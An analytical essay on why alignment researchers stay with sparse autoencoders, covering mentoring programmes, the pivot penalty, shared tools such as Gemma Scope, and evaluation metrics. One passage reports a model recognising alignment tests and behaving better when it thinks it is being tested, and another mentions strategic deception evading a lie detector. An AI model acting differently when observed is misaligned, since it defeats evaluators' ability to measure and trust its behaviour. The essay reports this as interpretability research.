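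About a fifth of the final projects in MATS's summer 2023 cohort were in mechanistic interpretability. After the next cohort, MATS announced that it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had only about 80 places. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some lower-rated ones for variety. Relatively few interpretability researchers were accepted as mentors, and MATS says it reduced interpretability's share deliberately.

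MATS announced this change before Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing SAE results in 2025, so it can't have been a reaction to them. But it shows that a programme can reduce its support for an area without persuading anyone already working there to leave. In the unsigned analysis, 8 of the 34 empirical streams for summer 2026 were in interpretability, not counting Nanda's.

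### The cost of moving to a new area

Research on scientists in general suggests that a newcomer is right to worry about moving. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. They measured how far each author had moved from her earlier work by looking at the journals she cited. If $\mathbf{a}$ lists how often her earlier papers cited each journal, and $\mathbf{b}$ does the same for the new paper, then

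$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The pivot is 0 if she cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the two lists share no journals. For example, suppose her earlier papers cited one journal 80 times and another 60 times, and her new paper cites only the first. The fraction is then 80/100, so the pivot is 0.2. Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals for patents.

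Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The researchers found this penalty for pivoting in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

These comparisons don't prove that moving causes the loss, because people whose work is going badly have more reason to move, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed researchers to move, such as the retraction of a paper they had built on but not written. Those researchers moved further than similar colleagues, and their later papers had less impact.

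Of these cases, retractions most closely resemble the situation of alignment researchers whose foundations have weakened. They avoid the problem that researchers choose whether to move, but they do not fully isolate the effect of moving. A retraction also damages the earlier work of everyone who relied on the paper, so some of the lost impact could come from the retraction rather than the move. A researcher deciding whether to leave would need to know how she would do if she stayed with the discredited work, which might be worse.

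The anonymous *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, also questions the measure's use of journals instead of fields and suggests the timing of rewards as another explanation for the penalty. If papers in a new area take longer to attract citations, an early count will make pivots look worse than they are.

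Because the pivot measure relies on journals, it can miss a change of method within alignment. A researcher who gave up SAEs for linear probes would probably cite many of the same machine learning conferences as before, so her pivot would be close to zero even though she had abandoned her whole method. The penalty is therefore better evidence about leaving interpretability for, say, biosecurity than about changing tools within interpretability. MATS's selection formula is similar in that distant experience counts against an applicant more than adjacent experience does.

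### The influence of a leading researcher

If a fellow's method depends on her mentor, it matters how much a leading researcher shapes what others work on. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

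After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published roughly 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These newcomers also drew on different earlier research, so they were doing more than continuing the dead scientist's work.

Few of these scientists held the editorial or funding posts that would have let them block rivals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Fewer newcomers arrived where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled journals and grants.

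A scientist's early death has little to do with how promising the field is, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between people who chose to move and people who didn't. It still doesn't show what the collaborators believed, because they may have been unable to continue without the money, data and ideas the scientist had provided. Whether beliefs or resources explain the result may not matter much to a fellow, since either way her work in the area depends on her mentor's.

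The interpretability researcher agarriga thinks one mentor had this kind of influence. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. This is one person's impression, and agarriga still thinks SAEs are promising, so he isn't claiming that Nanda led his students into a mistake.

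A living leader can also change direction, and new fellows will follow. By summer 2026, Nanda's stream was open to any suitable tool, including simple ones such as reading a model's written reasoning, and its description did not mention SAEs. His influence may have moved newcomers away from the method faster than published criticism alone would have. His earlier fellows also heard the new advice, but they had already written their papers on SAEs.

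### One project or many

The clearest evidence that people with a single project are slow to abandon it comes from drug development. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms that had many promising candidates with young firms that had not yet developed a successful drug and often had only one promising candidate.

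Young firms were more likely to take a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that it works. Their second-phase results were much worse, and fewer of their drugs went on to the third phase or won approval. Young firms seem to have applied a lower standard, because if they had applied the same standard to worse drugs, one would expect fewer of their drugs to pass the first phase.

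The pattern was stronger among young firms with large cash reserves, which suggests that the firms weren't advancing weak drugs because they needed money. Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable candidate, even when doing so would have benefited shareholders. A manager at a mature firm could drop a weak drug and move to another project.

The comparison with fellows is only an analogy. A fellow can start a new project in weeks, whereas a young drug firm may have nothing else to develop. She also has no shareholders, although the funder who pays her stipend is in a somewhat similar position. But like the manager, she may have nothing to show if she ends the project. If the analogy holds, extension funding meant to help fellows finish good projects could also help them continue bad ones.

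### Incentives after a negative result

If each fellow's project has a 50% chance of leading to a paper, a fellow with one project has a 50% chance of ending up without one. In the winter 2024–25 cohort, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. If the three projects succeed or fail independently, their mentor has only a 12.5% chance of getting no paper at all. The mentor can therefore tell one fellow to stop and still be likely to get a paper from the other two, provided they are working on something else. If all three projects depend on the same method, they may fail together, and the mentor's risk could be almost as high as the fellow's.

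In winter 2023–24, the benefits that mentors reported most often included helping new researchers and advancing their own projects. If a project tests an idea that the mentor is known for, a negative result may hurt the mentor's reputation as well as the fellow's. But mentors usually have jobs and earlier papers, so they have less to lose from a single failure.

A funder gains more from a negative result than the fellow who produces it. If she shows convincingly that a method doesn't work, other researchers can avoid wasting years on it. This may benefit the field far more than it benefits her, so the funder should want her to report the result early. But most of the harm falls on her, because she has to explain to her next employer why the project produced so little.

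Publishing the failure would solve part of this problem, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is an example from interpretability. Arthur Conmy's MATS stream mainly tests methods. Its fellows evaluate interpretability techniques on safety problems and compare them with baselines, so a fellow could write a good paper whichever method performed best.

A fellow who set out to improve a method and found that it didn't work will find it hard to convince readers, who can't easily tell whether the method failed or an inexperienced researcher made a mistake. She needs to test several versions of the method against strong baselines on a range of tasks, probably with only a few weeks left. Getting a modest positive result on one favourable dataset takes less work. She can do that instead without being dishonest or changing her mind about the evidence, and her mentor may not notice that she had a choice.

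A funder could change this by paying for the extra months a convincing negative paper requires. MATS's extension might already do this, because MATS describes it as open to fellows who show strong research potential and doesn't mention positive results. MATS hasn't published figures on how often fellows with negative results apply or get in.

### Whether skills transfer

People who doubt that fellows become locked in can argue that fellows learn much more than one method. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes this argument about a whole team. The team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now starts from safety problems and uses whatever methods work. It says its members' skills, tools and research taste transferred well. The skills it lists include manipulating a model's internals, investigating one strange behaviour in depth, and testing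 hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat this simpler technique.

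DeepMind's team says interpretability researchers were the best people for this job, even though the aim wasn't to explain the model. That seems plausible, because they already had experience changing activations and checking for side effects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, Nanda adds that these researchers have learned how easily other factors can mislead someone trying to explain a model's behaviour. A fellow who had spent a year on SAEs would know this too.

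Some of the fellows the team supervised at MATS did this broader kind of work. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model gains from being trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the version from before that training and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The earlier model could also backtrack but was bad at judging when to. When they used the reasoning model to decide when the earlier one should backtrack, the earlier one closed a substantial part of the performance gap.

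Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on controlling what a model learns in further training, without changing the data, when every training example contains a misleading cue. Several methods failed, including one that altered the training signal, before they found that they could remove the directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. The failures took time but didn't end the project, because its goal wasn't defined in terms of any of the methods.

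These examples show that people with interpretability training can do other useful work, but not how often they do. DeepMind's team chose the cases, calls its accounts of them stylised, and has an interest in believing that its skills transfer. Nanda's fellows are also a highly selected group who might have done well with any training. The new projects still involved models' internals, so they were fairly close to the earlier work.

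Other alumni have moved too. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* features Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored. He built interpretability tools and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, two people said they worked at least partly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at Anthropic. Such an employer presumably cares more about whether a fellow can run large experiments than about whether her first method worked.

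Even if skills transfer easily, a fellow still has to convince an employer that she has them, and her publications may not make this obvious. Casademunt and Juang had less to worry about, since their paper would have shown that they could solve a training problem whichever method had worked. A fellow whose project is to improve SAEs has tied her first paper to that one method.

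## Shared libraries, released dictionaries and courses

A research fellow with twelve weeks to produce a result needs a method she can get running in the first few days. Some methods come with free code, trained models and a course, while others would require her to build almost everything herself. The first users of a method write the code and train the models, which later users can reuse with almost no extra work or computing time. A method can therefore keep attracting newcomers because it is easy to start using, even after evidence has weakened the original reason for using it.

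Releasing a tool can even reverse which of two methods requires fewer resources. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally requires far more resources than a linear probe, but once somebody has released a trained dictionary, a newcomer can download it, whereas she still has to collect labelled examples for a probe.

### What the tools save a user

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, because he was frustrated by how little free software existed for looking inside language models. It lets a researcher load a model in a line or two of code, record any of its activations and change them while the model runs. The library supports more than 9,000 models from over 50 families, so she doesn't have to learn how each family arranges its layers.

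Decode Research's *SAELens* is a companion library for SAEs. It loads a trained dictionary with a single command and includes code for training new ones. Decode also runs Neuronpedia, a website with free tools that, according to its *Introduction*, need no setup and no GPU, the kind of chip researchers normally use to run models. Users can type in a sentence and see which dictionary entries respond. Even Anthropic, which has plenty of its own software, used Neuronpedia to display results from the library it released in 2025 for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer.

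In model editing, the equivalent is EasyEdit, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023. It puts many editing methods behind one interface, including the two best-known locate-then-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT, and supplies the code for scoring them. Someone with a new editing method can compare it with existing ones with little extra work, but any faults in the scoring will also affect the new results.

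Use of SAELens has grown quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens*, a page of package statistics, listed 2,577 downloads a month in mid-2024, soon after the first release. By April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* listed 16,800 a month. DepScope's *sae-lens* listed 18,241 a week on 1 May 2026, or about 79,000 a month at that rate. Downloads rose nearly fivefold in roughly the year after Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing SAE results.

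TransformerLens had 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, according to DepScope's *transformer_lens*. SAELens depends on TransformerLens, so installing SAELens usually installs TransformerLens too. Many of the people downloading TransformerLens may therefore be SAE users.

The growth in downloads is more believable than the totals. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* warns that such counts are highly inaccurate, and a researcher who reinstalls a library every time she opens an online notebook can be counted many times. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms also listed a rival SAE library, dictionary-learning, with 253 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 313 for SAELens, but only 194 downloads a month. Either the people who starred it seldom used it, or they copied the code directly from GitHub, which the download count would not include.

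These tools differ in how closely they are tied to one method. TransformerLens is as useful for linear probes as for SAEs, and its maintainers moved the SAE code out of it in version 2.0. Neuronpedia now supports probes and directions that users have found in other ways. A researcher who gives up SAEs can keep using both tools, so neither makes switching much harder. SAELens and the dictionaries themselves would be of little use to her.

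Neuronpedia began as a game in which people wrote explanations of what parts of a model respond to, and it collected over 10,000 of them. Its developers decided that the game served only one part of one research question, so they closed it in early 2024 and turned the site into a service for researchers.

### How a lead can sustain itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable to newcomers as more people adopt it, because earlier users find faults, write guides and share improvements.

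Suppose that a newcomer values method A at $a$ and method B at $b$ before counting other users, that each past user of a method adds $r$ to its value, and that $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already chosen each one. She chooses A when

$$a + r\,n_A > b + r\,n_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{r}$$

Suppose a researcher prefers B to A by 6 units, and each past user of an option adds 0.5 units to its value for her. Since $6/0.5 = 12$, she will choose A despite her preference if it leads by more than 12 users. From then on, everyone who shares her preference will also choose A, and its lead can only grow.

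Now suppose that half of all newcomers prefer A by 6 and half prefer B by 6, arriving in random order. While the lead is small, each person takes the method she prefers, and the lead drifts up and down by chance. Once either method is 13 users ahead, every later newcomer chooses it. If the two start level, each is equally likely to win, and this takes 169 arrivals on average. If A starts five users ahead, its chance of winning rises to 18/26, or 69%, and if it starts ten ahead, to 88%. A laboratory that gives away a good tool for A could easily provide as much value as ten early users.

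The timing of bad news also matters. Suppose new evidence lowers A's value by 4 for everyone, so people who preferred B by 6 now prefer it by 10 and will choose A only if it leads by more than 20. If A leads by 15 when the evidence arrives, these people go back to choosing B, but if it leads by 30, they keep choosing A. They fully accept the evidence and are still right to choose A, because so much more help is available for it.

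No one in this example is swayed by sunk costs or protecting a group identity. A funder could still change the outcome by paying for tools for B. At a lead of 30, tools as valuable as 11 users would be enough to make B attractive again to the people who prefer it.

The model exaggerates lock-in if the benefit of extra users levels off. If other users can never add more than 5 units to A's advantage, someone who prefers B by 6 will always choose B. The benefit plausibly levels off for a software library, since the ten-thousandth user probably finds few faults that earlier users missed. Researchers with a strong reason to prefer a less popular method should then be able to choose it, while those who are nearly indifferent will choose the popular one.

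### Tools that come with a theory

The computer scientist Sara Hooker describes a similar effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. In one of her examples, Google researchers in 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores for a neural network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group reported doing the task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. An assessment of neural networks based on their cost in 2012 would therefore have partly reflected the chips used.

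Hooker's argument is a reason to be careful when comparing methods. A new method without a library may do worse only because each person who tries it has to write a rough version from scratch. But a lack of tools doesn't explain why SAEs did worse than linear probes. SAEs had more elaborate tools and far more computing behind them, while researchers have been able to fit linear probes with ordinary statistical software for decades.

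*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), by the sociologist Joan Fujimura, explains how a theory and a set of tools spread together and drew many cancer researchers to oncogenes in the 1980s. The theory was that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer when altered. The tools were recombinant DNA techniques for isolating and copying genes, which had become standard enough that laboratories could learn them quickly and buy many of the materials. Fujimura calls the combination a standardised package. It gave researchers with different interests a problem they could realistically solve with the skills and equipment they had, and each group that joined made the approach look safer to funders and students.

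SAEs arrived as a similar package, with the superposition hypothesis as the theory, dictionary training as the technique, and libraries and released dictionaries that let researchers start at once. A student can learn the theory and produce her first result in the same week, so she can easily treat the result as support for the theory.

Fujimura's case also shows that popularity doesn't necessarily mean error, since oncogene research taught biologists a great deal about cancer. A package makes it easier to work on a problem whether or not the theory is right, so the number of people using it is little evidence for or against the theory.

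ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches interpretability to newcomers through tutorials that Callum McDougall wrote using the TransformerLens package. The tutorials include code to copy, exercises and solutions. A course like this can save students weeks, but they will probably first encounter sparse autoencoders as working code, before they know enough to ask whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

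### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has released the largest sets of free dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of freely downloadable language models. The team trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and at a few layers of a larger one. The dictionaries contain more than 30 million entries in total, though many probably overlap.

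Training the dictionaries in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope used over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The two percentages are consistent, since both come to roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Google trained the Gemma model on about 8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which comes to $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

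The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, around a million times the size of English Wikipedia. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days would cost at most about a tenth as much as regenerating it once. With the activations on disk, they could retrain a dictionary each time they wanted to try a different setting. Each further dictionary therefore cost the team much less than the first, and outside users could use the finished ones at almost no cost.

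Lieberum and colleagues released the suite because few researchers outside industry could afford to train one. Google DeepMind also hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. Within three months, Google was no longer the only supplier, because *Llama Scope* (2024) offered dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1.

The free dictionaries helped the method's critics as well as its supporters. Smith and colleagues began with Gemma Scope dictionaries when they tested whether SAEs could detect harmful requests. A critic who had trained her own dictionaries might have struggled to show that the problem was the method and not how she trained them. With a shared suite, critics can test dictionaries that the method's supporters made and recommend.

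After that test and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs and suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train them, even at some loss of quality. In December 2025, the same team released a much larger suite for the newer Gemma 3 models.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
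| Models with dictionaries for every layer | 2 and 9 billion parameters | Five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion |
| Versions tuned for chat | Some layers of one model | All five sizes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Data stored | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |

The figures for the second suite come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and the team's accompanying posts. To the company's knowledge, the suite was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

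In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complicated tasks, and were encouraged by the quality of the research that the first suite had made possible. They wanted people to use dictionaries to debug strange behaviour and trace computations across many layers, but were less excited about research into new kinds of SAE. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change of priorities and expresses hope that the suite will still be useful to others.

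According to a footnote in the same announcement, ARENA's material will switch from the 2024 dictionaries to the new ones. This was probably fairly easy to arrange, because McDougall led the work on Gemma Scope 2 and wrote the tutorials. The update may not add any teaching about SAEs. But without it, the exercises would have become outdated along with Gemma 2, and someone would eventually have had to decide whether SAEs still belonged in the course.

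### Lock-in or a useful service

Gemma Scope 2 can be read as a sign that the field, and perhaps the team, was locked in to SAEs. The main reason McDougall and colleagues give for releasing it is that many people were using SAEs. Some of those people were presumably using them because the first suite was free, and the second suite gives them and others a reason to continue. This is Arthur's feedback loop, and it would operate even if another method were better. The team also adapted its old training code and tutorial, so a second SAE suite required less new work than an equally ambitious release for another method would have.

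The other reading is that the team was serving people who found the tool helpful and hadn't changed its mind about the method's limits. It had never called SAEs useless, and had said it would keep them among its own tools. Google DeepMind lists research that the first suite enabled on false statements by models, on secret knowledge in models, and on training safer models. The new suite also includes the change to the training loss that Smith and colleagues had found promising, and it adapts dictionaries to chat data in the way that had done better in their tests. McDougall and colleagues suggest several open problems to users, including finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines. Earlier tests of this kind had gone against SAEs, so a team that wanted to protect the method would be unlikely to ask for more of them.

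Sunk costs explain little here, because a dictionary works only for the model it was trained on. The Gemma 2 dictionaries were already freely available, but they didn't work for Gemma 3, so the team had to spend computing time again on new ones. A list of successful uses doesn't quite justify that computing time, since some users might have obtained the same results with a probe or another technique that needs little compute.

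On balance, the service reading fits the team better, because its own research had moved elsewhere and it plainly told users so. Lock-in remains a reasonable worry about newcomers, who can now download dictionaries for every layer of ten models and may never ask what else they could use. Their choices would be more informative if the alternatives were equally convenient. A laboratory could release labelled datasets and ready-made probes with its next suite, at a small fraction of the suite's cost, and see which tools people use.

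Lock-in can also last only so long without fresh support, because each new family of models needs new dictionaries. A laboratory can decide each time whether to fund another set, and it could survey users first. Simply counting users would measure the effect of its last release.

### Coding agents and the cost of rewriting code

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, could weaken this kind of lock-in. A researcher who wants to try a method that has no library can ask an agent to write the code and convert her old experiments to the new method. In the invented case, suppose that 0.3 of the 0.5 units that each past user adds comes from code that an agent could now replace, leaving 0.2. Since $6/0.2 = 30$, A would then need a lead of more than 30 users, rather than more than 12, to win over someone who prefers B.

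Downloads of the shared library SAELens rose in 2026, whereas they should have fallen if many people were asking agents to write private replacements. But this is weak evidence that researchers are not abandoning shared libraries, because agents install libraries too. An agent that sets up a fresh copy of a project for every experiment could produce hundreds of downloads for one researcher.

Agents may even strengthen a popular library's lead. DepScope, which describes its service as package information for AI agents, gives each package a health score out of 100, including up to 20 points for popularity. It gave TransformerLens 75 overall, with 10 points for popularity. An agent that relied on such scores would favour libraries that many people already use, although maintenance and security count for more. Agents have probably also seen more examples of popular libraries in their training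 data, so they may use them more reliably.

Users of a shared library also get code that many people have already checked. Earlier versions of TransformerLens slightly rearranged a model's weights by default when loading it, to make analysis easier. Version 3 leaves the weights as they are, so the same experiment can produce different internal numbers unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The maintainers documented this change, but a coding agent's private rewrite of the library could contain a similar difference that nobody notices, and a researcher might mistake it for a discovery about the model. Agents can also write tests, which should reduce this risk, but the researcher still has to know what to test.

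An agent that writes a dictionary's training program in an hour doesn't reduce the computing and storage that training requires. By Lieberum and colleagues' figures, storing the activations for one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 100 tebibytes. McDougall and colleagues note that the computing needed for dictionaries that span many layers can grow with the square of the number of layers, though they found a way to avoid most of this increase. An agent might discover further savings, but until someone does, a small group will depend on the dictionaries a large laboratory has chosen to release.

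Easier coding should therefore help linear probes more than new kinds of dictionary. Most of the work in building a probe is preparing labelled examples, which language models can now help to write and sort. If agents also reduce that work, a newcomer could compare a probe with a downloaded dictionary in an afternoon.

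## Measures of success that a method can pass without working

A newcomer can compare a probe with a downloaded sparse autoencoder (SAE) by counting the mistakes each makes on a task such as spotting harmful requests. But SAE developers mostly compared SAEs with one another, using scores that apply only to SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced what is now the field's standard set of tests in *SAEBench*, where they write that most earlier work relied on metrics of "unclear practical relevance".

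Scores like these can improve for years while researchers learn little about whether the method works. One researcher changes the training loss, and her SAEs reconstruct activations slightly better. Another then improves on her version. Both have made progress by this score, but it can't be used to compare SAEs with a linear probe, which doesn't reconstruct anything. No result on it can therefore show that people should use something other than SAEs.

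Escalation and identity protection are both responses to bad news. A team may get very little bad news if its main score is specific to its method, so it can persist for years without anyone being biased. Fellows also have a reason to like such scores, because they can achieve a small gain over the last dictionary in twelve weeks.

### Reconstruction error

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE rebuilds activations by its explained variance:

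$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations $\mathbf{x}$, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. An SAE can score higher by using more dictionary entries at once, so researchers compare SAEs at the same sparsity, meaning the same average number of active entries.

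Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured its progress by how much it reduced their error. It later called this a tactical mistake. Zero error would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and the team didn't know what a lower but non-zero error meant, how low it had to be, or how to use it to learn what SAEs can do. The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success would show progress towards the real goal. Researchers can over-optimise for these too. In the team's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

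In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher favours scoring a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by the compute needed to train a model that performs as poorly as the original does with the SAE inserted. One estimate for GPT-4 was a tenth of its training compute, and Bushnaq knew of no better result. He found most papers' scores hard to convert to this measure. Even a good conversion would only show how much information the SAE loses, not whether its entries match concepts that the model uses.

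Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one part of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Each run may have found a different sample from a much larger set of real features, but a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error wouldn't notice the difference.

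### Automatic interpretability

The other common score measures whether people could understand the entries, using a language model in their place. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, one model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate an entry and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate model is given only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the entry, and guesses which ones do. The score is the proportion it gets right, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

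A high score means that someone can predict when an entry is active, not that the language model uses the entry or that the entry is more interesting than a list of words. A description can also score well when it is too broad. Suppose an entry responds to "bank" only in articles about finance, and its description is "the word bank". Passages chosen at random rarely mention river banks, so the description will score almost perfectly. The research group EleutherAI notes that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

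### Interpretable features in a random network

An interpretability score that measures what a network has learned should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token.

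In the control, the trained model received fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so its activations had no consistent connection with the text. Then 100 randomly chosen entries from each SAE were scored.

The interpretability score was close to chance for the control. For the random networks it was much closer to the trained model's score, and in many settings similar to it. The gap between random and trained networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. The control shows that the score is not high for everything. The score detects a connection between activations and text, but a network can have that connection without having learned anything.

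Text may supply the structure by itself. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so we can think of the input as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list with few non-zero values and the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are directions. If a layer multiplies this by random weights $\mathbf{W}$, the result is

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

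After the multiplication, the same few values are active along new directions, and an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues saw signs that random networks can also make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

The usual scores missed a difference between the trained models and the random networks. In the trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, entries at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few.

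Heap and colleagues took the idea of this check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed. Researchers kept using saliency maps and debated how much the test proved. Seven years later, Heap and colleagues still had to argue that random baselines should be routine in research on SAEs.

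### Dictionaries that learn only part of what they could

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, they fixed its directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with its encoder, the part that decides when each entry is active. In a third, they trained the directions but kept them within a set distance of their random starting points.

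The best restricted version came close to a fully trained SAE on all three tests of usefulness. It scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against the trained SAE's 0.90. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a single entry can identify a concept such as the language of a text. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing some entries can make a model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there.

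These figures make the restricted versions look closer to fully trained SAEs than they usually were, because the probing and editing scores come from different restricted versions. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two language models and three layers. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20, and they explained more variance in all 30.

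It also matters how random the restricted dictionaries were. The version that did best at editing had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $\mathbf{r}$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature $\mathbf{f}$, so an entry can move to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

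This entry has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the restricted dictionary has practically no chance of containing an exact match for a given feature, but every entry can still learn a partial match. Their results with tighter limits help separate the two possibilities. The table gives the scores for one type of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2.

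| Minimum similarity to random start | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

At a limit of 0.95, an entry can reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature, yet the causal editing score barely falls. It drops to 0.56 only when the directions cannot move at all. The score therefore depends on learning, but a little learning is enough for a good result. The sparse probing score hardly depends on the limit. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because the dictionary, with 73,728 entries, is large enough for a few to match almost any concept by chance.

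Their experiment with artificial data is a more direct test because they knew the true features. They combined 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs had respectable reconstruction scores, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the features. One found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows exactly the same number of active entries each time, found 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable.

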